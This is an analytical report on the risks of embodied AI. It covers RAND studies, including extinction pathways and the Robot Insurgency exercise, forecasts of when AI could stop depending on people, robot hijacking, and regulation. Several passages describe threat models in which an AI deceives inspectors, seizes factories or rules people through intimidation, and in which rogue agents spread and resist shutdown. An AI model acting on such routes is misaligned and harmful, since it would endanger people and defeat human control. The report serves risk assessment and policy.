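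Robots matter more for keeping an AI running without human maintainers than for controlling a chemical plant, which an AI could do through the plant's own computers. But an AI seems to have less need to survive if it uses greenhouse gases than if it uses disease, because the gases would keep heating the planet even if the AI stopped working. The Sociable's list of what an AI would need in the greenhouse gas scenario omits survival. An AI indifferent to its own destruction might therefore need only three of the four abilities, although Vermeer argues that killing the last people would take further action after society collapsed.

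The study also considers combinations of threats. A less deadly disease might be enough to cause extinction if an attacker also used nuclear weapons on the places where people survived, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Judging each method by itself therefore somewhat overstates how hard extinction would be to cause.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development over a risk this uncertain, because people value AI's likely benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent gases and improve surveillance for new diseases. Those measures would also make the same attack harder for a human group.

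### If an AI were already in control

Critics who work on existential risk think RAND examined the wrong step. They argue that those who seize power seldom kill all their subjects, because they only need to show that resistance is hopeless. Their example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, to surrender. If an AI gained control this way and then set out to cause extinction, it could take centuries and use any method.

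This is a good reply to anyone who takes RAND's result as reassurance about AI in general. Two of RAND's four requirements, deceiving people and surviving without them, would become much easier for a ruling AI to meet. It would no longer have to hide a chemical plant from inspectors, because it would have authority over them. It could also order people to build the robots that would later replace those people.

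The criticism doesn't show that an AI could gain control, which RAND did not study. Rotterdam is also a poor precedent for a system without a body, because Germany had already sent an army into the Netherlands and kept troops there for five years to hold the country. An AI with no soldiers or robots would have to rely on some people to police the others. Having plenty of time is not purely an advantage either, because workers could revolt during the decades it took to replace them. The critics assume that people would not regain control once they lost it, which is more plausible if the AI already has machines to enforce its rule.

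RAND's finding still holds for an AI that tries to kill everyone quickly while people are free to fight back, but it applies much less to slow extinction after a takeover.

The critics also complain that the study covers only three methods, when a far more intelligent AI might think of a fourth. They may well be right, but no study could answer that objection, because researchers can't list methods that humans are unable to think of.

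### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's crisis exercise deals with the earlier stage, when people can still respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Each run had different participants, who played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

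Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior government officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The makeup of the four groups varied a great deal. Everyone in the fourth group had worked in government, while nine of the 12 people in the third were junior analysts. A request that came up in all four groups therefore deserves more weight than one that came up in only one.

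The scenario's name is a little misleading. Smith and colleagues explain in a footnote that the AI controls water and power systems as well as robots and drones.

In the opening turn, a massive cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The participants found that the best response depended almost entirely on who had done it. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading, and a government could hardly ask for that help while mobilising against China.

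The participants identified some steps worth taking whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

In the second turn, a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. With no enemy state to deter, the participants turned to containment. All four groups considered cooperation with other countries, including China, vital, and looked for ways to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Many participants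 thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage.

### What the players found missing

Every group wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or what else would fail if they unplugged them. The government would also need help from the companies that build and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building a physical switch into each machine, since hijacked software might ignore a remote command. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that can stop every robot in a country would be an attractive target for an attacker.

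The participants also wanted people who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model and trace where it came from, though much of that expertise is in private companies. They asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a prearranged channel to the Chinese government. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet services that officials would use to organise a response. The participants most wanted a plan, which they said the United States did not have.

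Two groups discussed what to ask the public to do. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that frightened people would wreck equipment the country needed in order to recover.

These difficulties show a weakness in treating AI's dependence on people as a safeguard. The agents in the scenario still ran on electricity that people supplied, so people could in principle cut them off, but hospitals and water pumps used the same electricity. Cutting the agents off does less harm if workers can run a substation by hand, because they can disconnect its computers and still supply power to its customers.

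The exercise doesn't show how likely such a crisis is, because RAND's researchers wrote the attack into the script. They chose loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, because the harm could be so large. They told participants to assume that technology had changed little, then gave the agents the ability to seize factories. Participants also learned for certain after one week who was responsible, which real investigators might never find out. Still, their confusion is good evidence that experienced officials had no ready plan in 2025. It is unknown whether the tools they asked for would work, and RAND hopes to explore this by giving some of the tools to future groups.

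### Ten years or fifty

Vermeer is sceptical of forecasts of the probability of human extinction, which often range from 0 to 10% by 2100, and doubts that they help governments make decisions. Forecasts of when AI could stop needing people are easier to check, because they depend on factories and machines that anyone can count in the meantime.

Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI systems will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to happen within ten years, and possibly much sooner. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. His figures imply at least a 40% chance that it happens between 20 and 50 years from now, and a 30–40% chance that it happens later.

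Cotra and Lee differ partly because they see different problems with today's humanoids. Cotra blames poor control more than poor bodies, and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. He wouldn't be surprised if AI systems became clever enough for self-sufficiency within ten years but had too few suitable bodies.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about how long it would take to make enough robots. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the necessary physical abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Counterpoint Research expects companies to ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If annual shipments doubled every year, the total shipped would pass 100 million in 2036, which is close to the fast end of Lee's range. Most of the disagreement is therefore about when the scale-up begins. Cotra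 thinks it may already have begun, while Lee's median implies that a suitable prototype is still some 30 or 40 years away.

Cotra asked Lee whether they should simply extrapolate if everyone agreed the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling each year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably as output grows, but said that repair costs do not. If a robot works 100 hours a week in place of someone paid $30 an hour, it saves its owner $3,000 a week. But if it wears out an elbow motor every week, and each repair costs $3,000 including transport, the owner gains nothing even if the robot was free. Simple payback calculations like Binder's leave out repair costs.

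Lee also expects cheaper, tougher, specialised machines to do most of the work, while a person brings them parts or unloads them. Companies could then expand production profitably without ever automating the last 1% of a job.

### Two precedents for slow robots

Lee is cautious partly because he was once too optimistic. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia to see delivery robots made by the company Starship, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The hardware needed no breakthrough, and Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee suspects that the robots needed too much maintenance for a business with thin profits.

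This is good evidence that a working robot can take years to come into wide use, but weaker evidence about robots in chip factories, where the product is worth far more than a meal. If a shortage of skilled workers were holding back a new chip factory, its owner could afford a robot that needed a lot of looking after.

Driverless cars are a more complicated precedent. Lee recalls that ten years earlier, Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99%. Getting there required making a hundred times fewer mistakes, and nobody could predict how long that would take. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects it will take years more before most taxis are driverless, because the company has to obtain vehicles and win regulators' approval.

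But growth can be fast once the technology works. *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), from Understanding AI, the newsletter Lee writes for, reports that Waymo tripled its weekly rides in 2025, entered several new cities and began driving passengers on freeways. Waymo's history supports Lee's view that making a robot reliable takes a long time. It also partly supports Cotra, because the cars existed long before software could drive them safely, and a general improvement in AI might shorten that wait for many kinds of robot at once.

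### A route without humanoids

Some of Cotra's probability comes from a scenario that doesn't depend on humanoids, in which superintelligent AI systems direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines could supply AI systems with energy and materials without a conventional industrial economy. Cotra finds it hard to give this scenario a very low probability.

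Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it could take decades even for very capable AI. He compares the human body to a bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. A body that heals itself may be similarly hard to build.

This disagreement is much harder to resolve than the one about robots. The technology in question doesn't exist, so there is no trend to plot, and disappointing humanoid sales would lower Cotra's forecast without refuting it.

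### What would change their minds

When the moderator asked what they would look for over the next two or three years, both named signs that would count against their own forecasts. The table compares these signs with the evidence from 2026.

| Forecast | What would count against it | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: probably within ten years | General-purpose robot control stops improving | Robot models improved, and some handled new tasks and unfamiliar bodies |
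| Cotra | Automation fails to take over more of the work of making chips and power | No one has mapped how much of this work people still do |
| Lee: median of 50 years | The number of humanoids rises very quickly, even if they have poor hands | Shipments are on course to triple, but mostly for research, data collection and entertainment |
| Lee | Humanoids become cheap, reliable and easy to repair sooner than he expects | Some small models cost under $15,000, but evidence of long service is scarce |

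Lee considers humanoids in particular an early warning, because a company would buy a general-purpose body mainly for jobs that specialised machines couldn't finish. If robotics advanced quickly but few companies bought humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra would count specialised machines too, if they replaced people in the industries that AI depends on.

Lee also accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned equipment for them, perhaps with bigger knobs. This makes his forecast more sensitive to sales figures than his remarks about hands suggest. The tripling of shipments in 2026 should change his forecast a little. It would change it much more if most of the buyers were factories that then ordered again.

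### Forecasts of AI research ability

The AI Futures Project, known for its AI 2027 scenario, forecasts abilities that need no body. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They describe such a system as able to automate all white-collar work, so the forecast does not cover physical jobs such as plumbing or mining.

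Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was a report by METR, Cotra's employer. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by that date.

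They then estimated the arrival date in several ways. One projection, based on the recent trend in AI systems' research judgement, gives July or September 2027. Another, based on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them, gives mid-2028. The runs of their full model that match the new speed-up give a median of February 2027. These estimates roughly agree, but the agreement counts for less because several of the methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures.

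Outsiders cannot check the most important evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed key data that it considered commercially sensitive from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

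The group's dates have also moved in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought the date forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters ought to revise their views when the evidence changes, but anyone planning around one of these dates should expect it to move. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. This forecast differs from the group's by a year or two, compared with about four decades between Cotra's and Lee's.

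The AI Futures Project and Lee could both be right, because superhuman AI researchers might arrive in 2027 and still depend on human electricians in 2060. But their arrival would cast more doubt on Lee's forecast than on any other part of the sceptical case, because they could work on robot control, motors and repair methods at the same time. If they produced good robot control by the end of 2028 and demand then jumped, Denain and Rivière's estimates suggest that manufacturers could plausibly be making 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2031. Even in this fast case, AI systems would need people for several years.

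Those years might be dangerous, according to two warnings quoted in Mother Jones, neither of which depends on robots arriving first. Cotra expects AI systems that emerged from runaway self-improvement to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, sees a reasonable chance of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months, a view the magazine calls an outlier.

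### Whether organisations would keep up

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that advanced AI will transform society, but expect the pace to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They reject the belief that superintelligence will overcome these limits, which they call technological determinism. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basis for this view earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. American factory owners took about four decades after the first power stations opened to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because they had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked.

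This argument is stronger for physical work than for AI research. An AI company can start using its own new model on the day it finishes training, but mines, railways and power lines belong to thousands of owners with different equipment, regulators and insurers. Self-sufficiency would also require even the slowest essential industry to automate. Suppose there are 20 essential industries, each with an independent 90% chance of automating fully within ten years. The chance that all 20 do so is only about 12%.

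The 20 outcomes probably aren't independent, because a general-purpose robot that could maintain a mine could probably maintain a railway too. In the extreme case, the chance of all 20 together would be close to 90%. So the argument about organisations also depends on whether one kind of robot can learn most jobs.

The comparison with electricity also assumes that people stay in charge of the organisations. A factory owner in 1900 could put off buying motors for years. A company that AI systems had designed and managed from the start would have no established practices to change, and if it undercut its rivals, they would have to copy it or close. Slow adoption also doesn't restrain an AI that breaks into equipment without waiting for the owner to adopt it. Slow organisations might make such break-ins a bigger problem, because they would also be slow to replace vulnerable controls.

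Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. RAND's participants also called for resilience when they asked for backup systems. For a power company that automates its substations with robots, resilience would mean continuing to train and pay people who can run the substations by hand, even though the company bought the robots to save those wages.

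## How embodiment enters a risk assessment

How much a power company should spend on keeping those people depends on what its robots could do if an attacker or a faulty update took control of them, and on how many would be affected at once. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider the same problem for a whole country. They warn that millions of robots owned and used by ordinary customers could one day be "a software update away" from hostile control.

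### One software update away

Whoever can change a robot's software can change what it does. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million robots to clean hotels, and a far more capable AI model appears a few years later. An attacker who got into the manufacturer's update system could install that model on the robots, giving them new abilities overnight without any new parts. Vermeer and colleagues present this as a possibility, not a forecast, and note that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

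The harm would depend on the attacker. A lone criminal might use a hijacked home robot to stalk or assault someone, while a hostile state or an AI outside human control might attack infrastructure across a country. In the paper's most detailed example, robots, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Other vehicles block the roads to keep emergency crews out. About a million people live or work in the area. Repairs might also be slow if robots had taken over the work and few trained people were left.

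This attack would require somebody to supply explosives, in addition to a software update. Most robots also have bodies that limit what new software could do with them. Robot vacuum cleaners, which have no hands, vastly outnumber humanoids.

Vermeer and colleagues therefore worry most about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and an onboard computer powerful enough to run AGI. Mobility brings more people and equipment within a robot's reach. Hands let it use tools and operate machines designed for people. The onboard computer lets it keep acting after someone cuts its network connection. A robot that lacks any one of these features is much easier to contain.

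### Give a robot only what its task needs

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the possible protections in a pyramid, with safe design at the base. For example, a robot that develops a fault should move to the corner of the room or the side of the road and wait for someone to collect it. The next layer is security against hacking and hardware tampering. Law is at the top, and includes liability for manufacturers, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous uses.

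One of the paper's main design principles, least functionality, comes from cybersecurity, where administrators often remove programs that a computer doesn't need so that an intruder can't use them. A robot designer would likewise leave out hands if there was nothing to grasp, choose motors no stronger than the job required, and avoid spare computing power. The reasoning is that a hijacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. Anyone who wanted to add an ability would have to justify it.

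Customers will sometimes follow this principle without being told to. Lee expects specialised machines to do most physical work because they are cheaper and tougher than humanoids. But a company that sells one humanoid for a hundred different jobs can spread its development costs over all of them, and its customers are partly paying for the spare ability that lets them give the robot a new job later.

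Least functionality also does little to keep AI systems dependent on people. Fifty kinds of specialised machine, each unable to do anything outside its own task, might run a power station between them. An attacker would gain little by hijacking one of them, but AI systems would no longer need people at that station. Binder expects an automated economy to consist largely of such machines. A regulator could therefore prevent a good deal of violence by enforcing least functionality perfectly, and AI systems could still stop needing people.

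### The proposed bans and mandates

Vermeer and colleagues list about ten possible rules for mobile robots. The table gives five of them, with the main difficulty each raises.

| Proposed rule | Purpose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AGI out of robot controllers and use narrower AI | Stop robots taking actions outside their task | General abilities are what make the newest robots useful |
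| Allow software updates only by wire, while the robot is at an authorised charging station | Prevent hijacking and faulty updates during work | Urgent repairs have to wait until the robot returns |
| Block wireless signals except from authorised controllers | Prevent hijacking over the air | Robots that use remote models need a constant connection |
| Require a way to shut robots down remotely | Let people stop a malfunctioning robot | An attacker might disable it, or use it to stop every robot |
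| Limit speed, strength and range of motion | Reduce injuries | Some jobs need speed or strength |

Allowing only wired updates involves the hardest trade-off. Vermeer and colleagues point out that robots would still receive regular updates because they have to charge anyway. But remote updates let a company fix a whole fleet quickly, as Cruise did after its accident in San Francisco. Without them, a fleet spread across a country might keep a dangerous flaw for hours or days longer. The best choice depends on whether attackers or ordinary faults cause more harm, and nobody has good figures for attacks on capable robots.

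RAND's researchers find few restrictions, if any, that would limit dangerous combinations of abilities without hurting the economy. Malicious builders would ignore a ban, and honest companies might follow its wording while defeating its purpose. Inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. A limit on onboard computers would be especially hard to write, because developers keep finding ways to run capable models on less hardware. A computer that met the limit when a robot was sold might be able to run AGI five years later.

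For these reasons, Vermeer and colleagues would base most restrictions on where a robot works. For example, they would allow vacuum robots in ordinary offices but not in a military command centre. Their clearest exception is weaponised, generally capable robots controlled by AGI, which they would ban from all civilian use.

### The same AI model with three different bodies

An example with invented numbers shows how these features enter a risk profile. Suppose a capable AI model either has no body, controls 100,000 floor cleaners, or controls 100,000 humanoids that carry their own computers. The model can use networks and persuade people in all three cases, so the fleets add to the risks it already poses. Suppose also that sustaining AI systems takes 20 million people, and that each humanoid could do the work of four of those people.

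| | No body | 100,000 floor cleaners | 100,000 humanoids with onboard computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can one unit damage? | Nothing directly; a copy of the model acts through computers and people | Mainly privacy, with some risk of tripping people | Anyone nearby, and equipment that people operate by hand |
| How many units share a flaw? | Every copy of the model | Up to 100,000 | Up to 100,000 |
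| How much human dependence remains? | All of it | All of it | About 98%, if the robots have the right skills |
| Can people still switch it off? | Yes, at the data centre, unless copies have spread | Yes; they can also cut the connection or pick up the cleaner | Only if a stop control still works or someone can safely reach each robot |

The floor cleaners add very little to the risk. Their cameras could supply material for blackmail, but the model would still need a person to threaten. It could probably do far more damage by breaking into a company's computers than by driving a cleaner into someone.

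The humanoids could do more severe harm, and do it much faster, even though the same number of units share a flaw. Suppose a bad update makes all 100,000 dangerous, and a remote stop signal works on 99%. People would have to deal with the remaining 1,000 one by one. If the update also disables the stop-signal receiver, they would have to deal with all 100,000. A stop circuit that the robot's main software cannot alter would therefore be more useful than a slightly more reliable signal. Waiting for the batteries to run down may not work either, since UBTECH's Walker S2 can already change its own battery.

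Yet this frightening fleet would hardly reduce AI's dependence on people. The humanoids could do the work of 400,000 people, or 2% of the 20 million. Replacing all 20 million would take five million such robots, each in the right place and with the right skills. AI would therefore need a far larger fleet to be self-sufficient than to terrorise a city, and that fleet might include no humanoids.

If the humanoids' model ran on remote servers, people could stop it by cutting the connection. The robots would then need to fail safely, because a humanoid that goes limp while lifting a patient is dangerous too. Vermeer and colleagues propose that a failing robot's first priority should be to avoid people, its second to avoid critical infrastructure, and its third to go somewhere safe to await repair.

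None of these answers gives the probability of an attack or a bad update. An assessor would have to estimate that for each fleet, and a fleet of humanoids would presumably attract more attackers than a fleet of floor cleaners.

### Risks that an injury count would miss

Perlo and colleagues classify the risks of embodied AI as physical, informational, economic or social. The physical risks are deliberate and accidental harm. The informational risks include false information from a machine that people have come to trust, and surveillance, since a mobile robot can carry its cameras into rooms where nobody would install one.

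Economic risks include lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power. Employers who need fewer workers have less reason to meet workers' demands, and Perlo and colleagues think robots could help someone carry out a coup. Social risks include discrimination, unclear responsibility for accidents, and unhealthy attachment to robots. The classes of risk overlap, as Perlo and colleagues acknowledge.

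This scheme has no separate class for AI systems' dependence on people. An assessor who used only its four classes would record the full automation of a chip factory mainly as lost jobs. Perlo and colleagues come closest to the issue when they ask whether an embodied AI system should be allowed to build others, one of the questions they say policy has neglected.

Perlo and colleagues also compared the risk classes with American, EU and British rules for ordinary robots, driverless cars and AI agents without bodies. The rules were most developed for physical and informational risks. For all three technologies, they found a serious lack of rules on lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power and emotional attachment.

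Driverless cars were the easiest robots to regulate, because they mostly stay on roads and drivers already had legal responsibilities. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company legally responsible while a car drives itself. American rules require drones to broadcast their identity and location. Neither country had an equivalent system for home-care robots, and it was unclear which American regulator would oversee them.

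Perlo and colleagues found that certification was a major gap even for physical safety. Consumer laboratories know how to test materials and locks, but not how to test whether an AI system will behave sensibly in an unfamiliar kitchen. Few good tests existed for AI-controlled robots, and the rules were unclear about who should monitor the robots after sale. Responsibility is especially hard to assign when one company's new model runs on another company's old robot. They recommend certification before sale, with stricter tests for riskier robots, and a "black box" that records the minutes before an accident. The recordings would help investigators, but they would also give hackers more private data to steal.

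### Whether slow government is the largest risk

Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, sees these gaps as central to the problem. In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) argues that robots could spread faster than governments can notice their effects and respond. Liu divides the delay into three parts: governments may not see what robots are changing, may lack institutions able to act on what they see, and may take too long to help the people who lose out.

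The first delay occurs because most statistics count jobs, and robots often take over only some of the tasks in a job. A warehouse may keep every worker while robots gradually take over moving the goods, and the change may appear only as shorter hours or lower pay. The usual measure of automation, robots per 10,000 factory workers, doesn't show which tasks the robots do or whether a general AI model controls them.

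Liu proposes that large users of robots report their sites, models, operating hours and effects on workers. In one example, the authorities would review a warehouse company if its robots' hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. If robot hours rose from 50,000 to 65,000 (30%) and workers' hours fell from 100,000 to 85,000 (15%), the company would face a review even if nobody had lost a job. Liu stresses that the thresholds are illustrative. Companies might manipulate the figures, so someone would have to audit them.

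The title of Liu's paper claims more than the argument supports. Liu calls slow governance a "risk multiplier" because it lets other harms grow before anyone acts, but doesn't claim that it always causes more direct harm than job losses do. If robots remained clumsy for 30 years, slow governance would do little damage because there would be few harms for it to worsen. Liu also concedes that there is little direct evidence on the spread of robots with general AI models, because most of the available figures describe conventional industrial robots.

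The argument is stronger for irreversible harms. A government that notices falling wages two years late can still compensate workers, at least in part. If it notices two years late that AI systems no longer need people to run the grid, it may have lost a means of control that no later law can restore. Liu writes about labour and markets, not this danger, but the same reports from power stations and chip factories would help governments detect it.

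### European law on robots

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to address several dangers that worry RAND. They will have to protect safety-critical software against tampering, design control systems to withstand foreseeable attacks, and make machines record software changes. Machines that learn or act with some autonomy must stay within a defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Perlo and colleagues note that the regulation excludes cars and aerial drones, which have their own rules.

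The requirement for a defined task resembles least functionality, but it may do little to restrain a general-purpose robot. A manufacturer could define the task narrowly, as loading one kind of machine, or broadly, as housework, which would permit almost anything a robot can do in a home.

Mobile machines that work autonomously must also, where relevant, have a remote supervision function, and they must not operate when it is inactive. The supervisor can stop or start a machine or move it to safety. The requirement does not limit how many machines one person may supervise, which could matter in an emergency. A power cut, for example, caused too many Waymo cars to send requests for help at once.

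Stopping a humanoid is also more complicated than stopping older machines. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the power to its motors. This works well for an arm on a pedestal, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on someone. The regulation allows the power to stay on if the machine monitors that it remains stopped. Such details are one reason humanoids need their own standard, and the International Organization for Standardization announced in May 2025 that it intended to write one.

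An independent organization must check safety functions that depend on self-evolving machine learning. But if a conventional sensor stops the robot when a person comes near, the AI model that controls the robot's hands may not need this check.

The EU's AI Act would have applied its requirements for high-risk AI to some machinery from August 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed these requirements and largely moved AI-controlled machinery out of the Act. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The change removes much of the overlap between the two laws that Perlo and colleagues complained about. It also means robots sold in the 18 months after January 2027 may have to meet the new machinery rules but not yet the additional ones for high-risk AI.

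The Act still covers AI that acts as a safety component in electricity or water supply, which could give the AI a body in the wider sense even without a robot. Its high-risk requirements will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. If a supplier has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before then, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes that design.

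### China's standards for humanoids

China is writing standards specifically for humanoids. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) describes a framework from February that ranges from components to safety and ethics. In August the industry ministry, MIIT, proposed formulating at least 100 key standards by 2028, including ways to grade what humanoids can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). By October regulators had approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings (Gasgoo, *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots*, 2026).

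Compulsory rules are at a much earlier stage. MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), dated 2 December, invites comments on plans for nine mandatory standards. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that they would cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data, record-keeping and the management of the machines, and that drafting would take 18 months. If humanoid output kept tripling every year, it would grow about fivefold in that time. Under Liu's definition, a consultation doesn't end the delay in governance, because it places no enforceable duty on anyone.

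Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the proposed standard would require each robot to have a unique, tamper-proof identifier. Investigators could use it to trace a dangerous robot, and inspectors could use it to find every unit with a known flaw. For a risk assessment, this requirement may be more useful than the rule against robots encouraging emotional dependence, which has received more press coverage.

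The science ministry issued separate ethics guidelines on 30 November. Under the guidelines, developers should let people take over from a robot and suspend or terminate its operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). This would help people keep the ability to switch robots off, but it would not keep enough people trained to do the robots' work afterwards.

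### What AI companies' safety frameworks cover

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The 2025 editions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no threshold for controlling robots or acting in the physical world.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 sets thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for automating AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, along with reasoning that might help a model escape human control. The companies revise these documents often, so an assessor should check the current versions.

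The omission is easier to defend for direct physical harm than for human dependence. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, and today's humanoids are too few and too clumsy to cause that. The thresholds for cyberattacks also partly cover robot hijacking. Companies can also study robot safety outside these frameworks. Perlo and colleagues credit Google DeepMind with work on safety tests for robots.

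But no threshold in these editions depends on whether AI systems could maintain their own power stations or make their own chips. OpenAI lists autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and acquire the resources to keep running, as a subject for research. A model could do that on rented servers that people still maintain. Each framework covers one company's models, but self-sufficiency also depends on robots and factories that other companies build. A company could stay below every threshold while its customers automated the work that AI systems need people to do.

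### What an assessor could measure

Vacuum cleaners would dominate a simple count of robots, so assessors need separate counts of robots that can move freely, use tools or run capable models onboard. China's proposed grading system might eventually help with this. Even the number of humanoids is uncertain. According to Global Times, an MIIT official said in October that China expected to make more than 100,000 in 2026, about twice Counterpoint Research's forecast of worldwide shipments. Because the gap is so large, assessors should ask what each source counts as a humanoid.

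For hijacking and faulty updates, the most useful figure is the largest number of capable robots that a single update could change. Suppose a country has 200,000 humanoids, 180,000 of them accept remote updates, and half of those run one supplier's software. One bad update could reach 90,000 robots. Splitting the 180,000 equally among five suppliers would cut the figure to 36,000, provided the suppliers didn't share an underlying model or update service. A robot that updates only by wire should still count as open to remote update if its charging station automatically downloads the manufacturer's updates.

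Assessors need a different measure for human dependence. Cotra's proposed count of the people needed to sustain AI systems would show how far robots had replaced them, especially if researchers broke it down by skill and country. Liu's reports on robot and worker hours could supply some of the data. Assessors should also count the people who could take over if the robots stopped. A power company might need only 50 line workers on an ordinary day but 500 to restore the grid by hand after an attack. If it trains only 50, people will have lost much of their ability to manage without the robots.

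Operators could run unannounced drills to measure whether people can still switch robots off. They might send a stop command to 1,000 robots chosen at random and count how many are still moving a minute later. They could then repeat the drill with the main network disconnected, since an attacker might cut it first.
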